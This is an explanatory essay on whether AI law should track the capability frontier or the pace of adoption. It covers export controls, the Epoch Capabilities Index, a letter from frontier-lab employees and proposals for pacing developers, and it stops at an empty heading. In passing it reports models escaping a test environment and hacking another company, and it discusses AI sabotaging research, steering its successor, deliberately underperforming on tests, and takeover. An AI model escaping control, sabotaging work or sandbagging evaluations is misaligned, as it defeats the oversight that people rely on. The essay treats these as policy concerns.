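# Should AI Regulation Follow the Capability Frontier or the Pace of Real-World Adoption?

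## The question and the terms it depends on

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about whether it should follow the pace of advances in AI capability or the pace of adoption. A new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can appear every few weeks. A hospital or court that wants to use such a model may take years to change how it works, because somebody has to test a product, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and rewrite procedures.

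Some researchers and officials hold that law must keep up with the capability frontier, meaning the most that the best AI models can do at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. They argue that models improve faster than any legislature can act. Others hold that harm comes when people put AI to use. They want law to follow adoption, meaning how many people, firms and institutions use AI, how often and for what. They argue that institutions adopt AI slowly enough for law to adapt. The two camps disagree about facts, but they also use some of the same words, especially "diffusion", to mean different things.

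### The pacing problem

Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, a difficulty that scholars of technology law call the pacing problem. For AI, its size depends on legislative lead time, which runs from the proposal of a bill or regulation to the day its duties apply, and on release cadence, which is how often developers release new frontier models. If the lead time spans several releases, legislators debate one generation of models and the duties apply to a later one. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives reasons to expect the problem to be unusually bad for AI. AI systems are hard to understand and may have abilities that their makers do not know about at first. Engineers at some leading companies report that current models write most of the code for the next ones, which could speed up progress further. People also tend to underrate exponential growth. The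 International Energy Agency, for example, predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. A government that wants to regulate well also needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft suitable legal powers.

A law can fall behind a technology not only by coming late, but also by coming early and regulating the wrong thing. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock take this as a warning against basing laws on guesses about where a technology will go, especially since regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist.

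The pacing problem compares law with "technology", and the comparison comes out differently for technology in the laboratory and technology in use.

### From invention to diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate these in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their normal technology view is that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish four things:

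- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. It may require changes to how firms work, to social norms and to laws.

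Legal work illustrates these stages. The invention was the large language model, and in 2023 one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the US bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this score indicates little about practising law, since the exam tests legal knowledge far more than the skills lawyers use with clients and courts. Innovation begins when a company builds a product on the model. A tool that sorts incoming requests by area of law is fairly easy to check because each request has a right answer, but a tool that drafts court filings is harder to check because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Adoption happens when a law firm decides to use the drafting tool. Diffusion would mean that many firms use it and then reorganise around it, with fewer junior lawyers, different fees and new court rules about who vouches for a filing. GPT-4 is long out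 of date, but a better model still has to go through the later stages before legal practice changes.

Different things limit the speed of each stage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely let early versions make millions of mistakes on real roads. With electricity, the last stage was slow. Factory owners saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

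Epic, which sells medical-records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. They also report that, among about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. But hospitals adopted the sepsis tool before anyone had found its central flaw, so slow adoption on average does not guarantee careful adoption in each instance.

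Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this scheme that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, because they expect both benefits and risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI. That conclusion is one of the main points in dispute, but the four stages are useful to either side.

### Three things called diffusion

Writers on AI policy use "diffusion" for at least three processes, and these move at different speeds.

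Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" to mean the growth of adoption. So do Schneider and Mittelsteadt in their 2023 essay *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, where they urge the United States to get AI into its firms, schools and government offices. They call diffusion the real bottleneck and want policy to speed it up.

Another process is proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors through open models, falling prices, copying or theft. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer loses control of the model once it publishes the weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw a model, but it cannot recall weights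 that thousands of people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

"Diffusion is slow" can therefore be true of adoption and false of proliferation, even for the same model. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in software. A hospital that wants to use it to protect its systems needs a budget, a contract, a security review and staff who can act on the results. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker needs only to download them and have a computer that can run them. The hospital's delay depends on how fast an organisation can change, while the attacker's depends mostly on how long it takes before someone publishes,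 copies or steals a model that good. The attacker's delay therefore also depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

Schneider and Mittelsteadt describe both speeds in one essay without contradicting themselves. They expected America's lead in AI algorithms to be short, because researchers change employers, spies steal models and open-source developers catch up. They also feared that productive use of AI across the economy could take decades, as it had with electricity.

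Adoption statistics cannot settle questions about proliferation, because a national survey of AI use would not detect a few hundred people gaining a dangerous ability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "adoption is about software use, not availability", and the risk of some kinds of misuse depends on availability. Wide availability does not prove adoption either, since a model could be downloaded a million times without any firm reorganising its work around it. Access to a capability also does not guarantee a successful attack, which may also require skill, materials and a target with weak defences.

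### Chips, models and borders

Trade officials use "diffusion" for the international spread of AI chips and models. The best-known case is the "AI Diffusion" rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's guide, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, promotes "responsible diffusion" of AI and warns against "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models, and the rule was an attempt to allow the former while preventing the latter.

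The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Eighteen allies kept almost unrestricted access to American chips. Adversaries stayed effectively cut off; the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists China, Russia and North Korea among them. Most other countries were each limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though a country could double its limit through an agreement with Washington. Companies that met security conditions could get standing authorisations instead of separate licences. A large American cloud company with such an authorisation could build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

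The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. No existing model met the threshold when the rule came out. Open-weight models were exempt, and the threshold would rise automatically as they improved. Restricting exports of a closed model's weights would have achieved little once anyone could download an equally good open model.

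Most of these duties never took effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal took another 18 months, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still counted as guidance, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

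After the withdrawal, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The Congressional Research Service noted that the rescinded 2025 rule would have restricted this. In November 2026 the government addressed the problem with a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipping chips.

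The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. It requires a licence for advanced chips that the seller knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of chip power, summed across the data centre or a group of linked ones. An operator that bought chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese firm above the threshold. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get one.

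Morrison Foerster lists two further changes. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

Both rules deal with who can obtain computing power, and neither measures whether anyone in Malaysia or Brazil uses AI at work. A country can import many chips without any change in how its hospitals and courts operate.

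### What it means for a law to track a pace

A law tracks the pace of capability or adoption if its scope changes as capability or adoption does. Whether it does depends on what the law measures, whom it binds and when it applies. A law's trigger is the measurable condition that brings a developer or a model under it.

The weight controls of 2025 were built to follow the frontier. They covered models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, bound the company that wanted to export the weights, and applied before the weights left the country, however few people used the model. Because the threshold moved, the controls would have tracked how far closed models were ahead of open ones more closely than the frontier itself. The remote-access rule of 2026 also concerns frontier computing, but its figure is fixed at 12,000,000 units. Chips gain processing power with each generation,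 so unless BIS revises the figure, it will correspond to fewer and fewer chips and the rule will not track the frontier.

Rules that follow adoption apply to how a technology is used. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI, based on their medical purpose, regardless of how much computation went into them. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses that it classes as high-risk. Such rules can apply before any harm occurs, as with FDA approval, which comes before a device reaches patients. Other rules are introduced after harm, as happened with the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices in which automated high-speed trading is thought to have played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

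One statute can address both capability and adoption. The AI Act has rules on high-risk uses, and its Code of Practice has transparency and incident-reporting requirements for developers of general-purpose models.

### Measuring the frontier

Any claim about how fast the frontier moves needs a measure of capability. Once the best models all score close to 100% on a single benchmark, or standard test, it can no longer be used to rank them. To avoid this problem, the research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

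The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for every benchmark, so that the following formula fits the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Scores are near zero for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones, and the slope sets how quickly they rise in between. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. For example, if an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one on a hard benchmark, the middling model's two scores help to show how much harder the second benchmark is, so all three models can be placed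 on one scale.

Epoch AI chose the index's units, which the formula leaves open, so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, as its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. A 20-point gain on this scale therefore equals the gap between those two models. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), proposes using such estimates to forecast capabilities and to detect sudden accelerations, including any caused by AI doing AI research.

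The main weakness of the ECI is its assumption that one number can capture a model's abilities, which Epoch AI's own *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language account of the paper, calls over-simplified. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ. It argues that the ranking may be sound but the size of the gaps depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 150 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 170. It adds that benchmarks develop along with the models they test, so an apparent acceleration in 2024 may be partly an artefact of measurement. The ECI provides better evidence that models are improving than of exactly how much faster they are improving. It also covers only models that someone has tested, which may not include a company's most capable internal model.

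Adoption has no equally standard index, and different measures give very different impressions. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Whether a law treated AI as widespread or marginal would therefore have depended on whether it counted users or hours. Both figures are now more than two years old.

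### The points in dispute

People who would have law follow the frontier and people who would have it follow adoption part on these questions:

- How slow is law? Several frontier models may come out between a bill's proposal and the day its duties apply, but this matters less if the bill does not depend on what any particular model can do.
- How fast does AI spread? Firms, hospitals and courts may be slow while individuals are quick, and consumer chatbots are the obvious test of any general claim that adoption takes decades.
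- Which catastrophic risks depend on which pace? One capable and malicious user might be enough for some disasters, while others require that many institutions have come to rely on AI.
- Can executive power fill the gap? The chip rule of November 2026 bound companies on the day of its publication, but the rule of January 2025 shows how easily the next administration can drop such a measure.
- What do short timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) change? In its strong form, AGI means AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work of top humans, as well or better, and faster and cheaper. If it is only a few years away, lawmakers may not have time to learn from adoption before they have to act.
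- How should a statute be written? Its authors have to choose a trigger, and then decide who may change that trigger when the technology moves on.

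## The case for following the frontier

By 2023, researchers, including some at AI companies, were arguing that the most capable models need their own rules. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for frontier models, which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They had in mind models that might evade human control, for example, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use was that dangerous, but they wanted the rules to cover models that might be, because nobody can reliably predict which new model will be the first.

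The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" gives three reasons for regulating frontier models separately. A model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect and has trouble detecting. Once many people can use the model, the developer cannot reliably stop them from misusing it. The model may also proliferate quickly, which lets people get around the developer's safeguards. If this is right, a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may get it only after the model has spread too widely to be recalled.

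Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted duties to begin during development. Companies would register and report their frontier projects, test models for dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts examine the models, and reassess them when new information came in. A supervisory authority could punish violations, or the government could require a licence. They also wanted a process for revising safety standards fast enough to keep up with the technology. They warned against overregulation and conceded that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough to put into law.

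### The fastest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology view challenges this case because they expect most risks to arise when people deploy AI, and they expect deployment in high-stakes work to be slow. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, replied in about the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can, but argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the speed of deployment. It says Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis predictors.

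They cite the social network X as an example of how little caution some companies show. In July 2025, X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, and the chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

The reply also explains why chatbots spread differently from older AI tools. A hospital has to formally decide to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. One of the reply's authors, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, does this regularly, as do a growing number of colleagues. The reply cites a study, then a year old, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

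Those figures are about two years old or more. They also count anyone who uses AI at all, so a lawyer who relies on it for every filing counts the same as one who tries it once a month. They do support the narrower claim that AI can enter skilled work without an institution's approval. When that happens in a hospital, its own testing and purchasing rules do not protect the patient, which is a reason to put some duties on the developer. Rules about use still matter, because a court can hold a lawyer responsible for citing cases that a chatbot made up, whether or not anyone approved its use.

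Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that widespread AI use in 2024 took up only a small share of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that the Trump administration's tariff rates matched a formula that popular chatbots suggested for setting tariffs. The government denied having used AI. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, a few minutes of AI use would have affected world trade. The evidence is circumstantial, but the general point is sound, since a single consequential decision would barely show up in a survey of hours.

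According to the AI Futures Project, three groups of adopters matter most:

- AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so nothing much stops them from putting a new model to work at once. If AI comes to do most of their research, each model could help to build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
- Politicians and their staff can use AI while they decide how to regulate it. In a survey that the authors cite, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.
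- The military was also buying. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

The evidence is strongest for the AI companies, and it has grown since. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code does not mean proportionally more scientific progress, but it leaves little doubt that AI companies adopt AI quickly. The evidence on government is weaker, because frequent use by staff does not show that AI changes policy. The authors infer from the military contracts only that the Pentagon plans to use AI for something. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their prediction of slow adoption does not cover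 it.

The AI Futures Project concedes that industry will be slower where AI needs robots and rebuilt factories. Its argument requires only that a few powerful organisations move fast.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company.

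Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

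The reference to competition explains why the signatories turned to government. A company that slows down by itself may lose customers to a less careful rival. If a law slows all companies together, and somebody can check that they comply, none loses ground to the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid progress, also said that AI development might have to slow to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

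Many signatories have in mind something milder than a halt. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, described a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in the same debate that when humans did the research, there was a natural gap between models, in which researchers could test the last one and companies could fix their software. If AI does the research, that gap could shrink to almost nothing, and Hammond wanted companies to agree to restore it.

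The letter is good evidence of what people inside the companies fear, but it gives no data, so it is weak evidence that those fears are justified. The signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by one count that Mowshowitz quotes, though senior people were well represented. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less certainty about how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter too soft. He objected in particular to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence.

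Some legislators also think they need developers to cooperate, even after passing laws on frontier AI. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three such state laws wrote, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Four ways to pace American developers

"Pacing" can mean almost any policy that affects speed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction create AI above a specified level of capability. Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project and describe their four options as tentative, the product of about a week's work. They would start with the simplest and move towards the harder ones as the government gained experience.

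The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The pause is proposed as a stopgap, and would be skipped if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far away. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. Taken literally, this rule would also leave none for safety experiments, which are one of the main reasons to want more time. A pause also delays useful advances along with dangerous ones. IFP mentions new cures for diseases as one loss that a slowdown could cause.

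The authors' next option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the shares. The law would require the company to publish the results of all work done under the safety share and, with some exceptions, the code, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge which experiments count as safety research. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but its competitors would benefit from work it had paid for. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

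Lifland and colleagues admit that publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies would avoid testing their newest methods if they had to reveal them. They would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and work out the details before raising it. They also admit that fixed shares slow progress mostly at lower capability levels. They would rather slow it later, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety research. Under a fixed share, the amount of research compute also grows with a company's total compute. If the total grows fivefold, 5% of the new total equals 25% of the old one. Regulators would have to keep tightening the shares to hold research compute steady, and they would depend on a capability index that companies have reason to game. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could catch a company that trained its models to do badly on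 tests.

Instead of limiting compute shares, the government could limit which models may help with AI research. The authors suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then use a new model before the company used it for research, which would reverse the usual order and give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. Because the limit is based on age, it would move forward with the frontier without being amended, unlike the fixed capability limit the authors also consider.

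An auditor would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research. The authors think this is feasible with practice, but they worry that exemptions for testing and safety work would create loopholes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends, which may be a worse problem. If a company keeps updating a model, it could argue that the nine months began with the original version, while a regulator could argue that every update restarts the period. The commenter also feared that capabilities would build up while developers got too little real-world feedback on whether their models were aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend.

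The most ambitious option is an enforced ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit. This ceiling, unlike a rule about speed, would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misaligned model, and would let it move quickly when it had good evidence of safety.

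The authors illustrate the limit with numbers. Suppose it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose also that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the authors get an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month. The chance of getting through is then

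0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.58

which means a total risk of about 42%. But this uses the length of the full-speed period, and the point of regulation is to take longer. If the same transition took 30 months, the limit would have to be nearer 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The authors call even their own figure enormously high. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight-hour.

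Nobody yet knows how to measure a monthly risk of 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no set of similar past events and no precise model from which to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgment and can differ by orders of magnitude. If one assessor says 0.1% and another says 10%, an equal weighting gives about 5%, and what happens to the company depends on which assessors were chosen. Lifland and colleagues accept that the assessments would be subjective, that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. They still consider a well-run version the best of their options.

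A ceiling that held back a finished model could also be very expensive. Ball argued in June 2026, a month before signing the letter, that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay loses them revenue (quoted in Willison, 2026). This would matter less if the government delayed all the leading models equally, but risk assessments apply to one company at a time.

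### Auditors, legal powers and China

Most of these options need auditors with deep access to companies, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it when an audit becomes inconvenient. Bank examiners do not have this problem, because the law gives them access.

Lifland and colleagues say that the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. Another reader of their blog disagreed, since no existing statute mentions compute shares or capability limits, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. A process begun in August 2026 would then end between 2030 and 2032. Lifland and colleagues want aggressive pacing to start when AI can fully automate coding, and their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws in days. But if the four-to-six-year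 estimate is right, it is an argument against their plan and for drafting a law early.

All four options would bind only American companies. The authors argue that the options would also slow Chinese developers, who would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The authors estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Domestic pacing could therefore gain roughly a year. If China did not follow, the United States could speed up again. The authors also argue that racing may not preserve the lead, since American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state.

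### Which steps need rapid progress

Several arguments for following the frontier hold even if most institutions adopt AI slowly. A model can surprise its developer before anyone else has used it. A thief needs to steal only one copy, and a company can run its own model internally without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. A law that applied only when a company sold a model would cover none of these cases. The arguments also hold without an explosion in capability, as long as models become dangerous sooner than legislators can respond.

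The AI Futures Project goes much further. It expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years of its reply, and to produce AI capable enough to overcome other obstacles to adoption, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. If that is right, slow adoption today is a poor guide to the pace of adoption afterwards. Otherwise, fast adoption inside AI companies could still produce better models quickly, but hospitals and factories would remain slow to adopt them.

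Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits the speed of AI development itself, as it did with self-driving cars. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same limit for travel-booking agents, and add that people may not want to be the test subjects. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the two decades that self-driving cars needed to how inefficiently current AI learns from experience, and says future AI may learn better. The example of teenagers shows that learning in the real world can be fast, but not that AI will soon learn as efficiently as they do. AI research may also be easier to speed up than the development of self-driving cars, because many experiments run entirely in a data centre.

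The case for some pacing options depends more on rapid progress than the case for others. A pause has large drawbacks whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. The nine-month rule has only small drawbacks if models improve slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one. It restricts companies severely only if progress is very fast. Lifland and colleagues suggest that people who doubt recursive self-improvement might accept the rule for that reason.

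## The case for following adoption

People can want law to follow adoption without believing that AI progress is slow. The normal technology view is the best-developed version of this position, and its proponents expect AI to keep getting more capable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) bases the view on the claim that many steps lie between a more capable model and an effect on society, and that people outside the AI companies control many of them. Hospitals, professional bodies, courts and regulators can therefore shape the outcome without controlling how fast models improve.

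They mean this partly as a prediction and partly as advice. Existing laws, such as the rules for approving medical devices, are part of what slows AI adoption. Slow adoption is therefore a poor argument for leaving AI unregulated, since adoption might be faster without regulation.

### What slows AI down

Testing takes time where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that errors like the one in Epic's sepsis tool, where an input revealed the answer, are hard to catch in a complex model because testers cannot foresee every condition in which people will use it. Testers also miss simpler problems. The developers of the early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect long conversations, which made it erratic, and Google seems never to have tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Those failures did little harm, but they give hospitals good reason to test for longer.

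In April 2025 they knew of no case in which institutions had rapidly adopted AI for consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way, and they predicted that such adoption would stay slow. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the safety limit on adoption is weak in a sector where accidents could hurt many people.

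Organisations also have to change. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, partly because manufacturers in each industry had to find the right layout for an electrified plant by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, so they give little weight to surveys that count how many people use generative AI but not how often. The comparison is limited because factories had to install machinery, while a new AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* grants that this probably makes adoption slightly faster.

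Another limit is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have never written down. An insurer's claims department may know which of its rules to bend and when. An AI system has to learn this on the job, through trial and correction, and what it learns at one insurer may not apply at another. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy also limit how much of this experience an AI company can collect. New knowledge about people takes even longer to acquire because it requires experiments such as drug trials or changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly.

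Benchmarks lead people to expect faster change than they get, because a test needs questions with clear right answers, and the most important work in a profession often has none. Forecasts can have the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question of when machines will match human intelligence depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so we can learn little about work from the forecasters' 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer studies in which professionals use a finished tool in realistic conditions. By early 2025 such studies generally showed modest benefits, with AI helping workers more often than replacing them.

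One of their examples is outdated. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Software is unusual, though, because programmers can test code quickly and the companies that build the models employ many of the people who use them.

### Why the speed of invention matters so little to them

Most of these limits lie outside the model, so a better model does not remove them. If AI cut the time needed to design a promising drug from years to a day, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use trials as an example of this kind of limit and would like to find safe ways to shorten them. Until someone does, lawmakers have about as much time as before to adapt the law on how companies test and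 sell medicines.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impact. They say their argument would hold however fast the methods improved, but it depends on the premise that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. That premise is nearly self-evident for lost jobs or unfair decisions about welfare payments. It is much less obvious for a model that does damage while its developer is still testing it, a case they came to take more seriously in 2026.

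For most risks, they want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, sector by sector. Their model is self-driving cars. Several American regulators, federal, state and local, set standards and gathered evidence, and a company knew that it could lose its licence. Cruise did, which they think was a big part of why it fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Regulation worked less well for social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The cause of a car crash is much easier to trace. Following adoption therefore works best where somebody can see the harm and connect it to a product.

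Supporters of following adoption also think premature rules can write the wrong categories into law. A statute might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, even if one insurer uses it to refuse claims and another only to read scanned forms. Good law can speed up adoption, as when the US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, or when aviation rules for small drones in 2016 gave businesses the certainty to start using them.

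Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument would fail if institutions adopted AI for consequential tasks so quickly that regulators could act only when it was too late. Safety regulation would then be much harder, so they call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track.

The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for the online law journal Jotwell in June 2026, concludes from it that laws against the catastrophic dangers of AGI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. The argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Ohm also thinks the word "normal" rightly puts the burden of proof on those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology. But assigning the burden of proof does not settle how much evidence a legislature should wait for, and waiting is dangerous if the first clear evidence is a disaster.

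### Resilience

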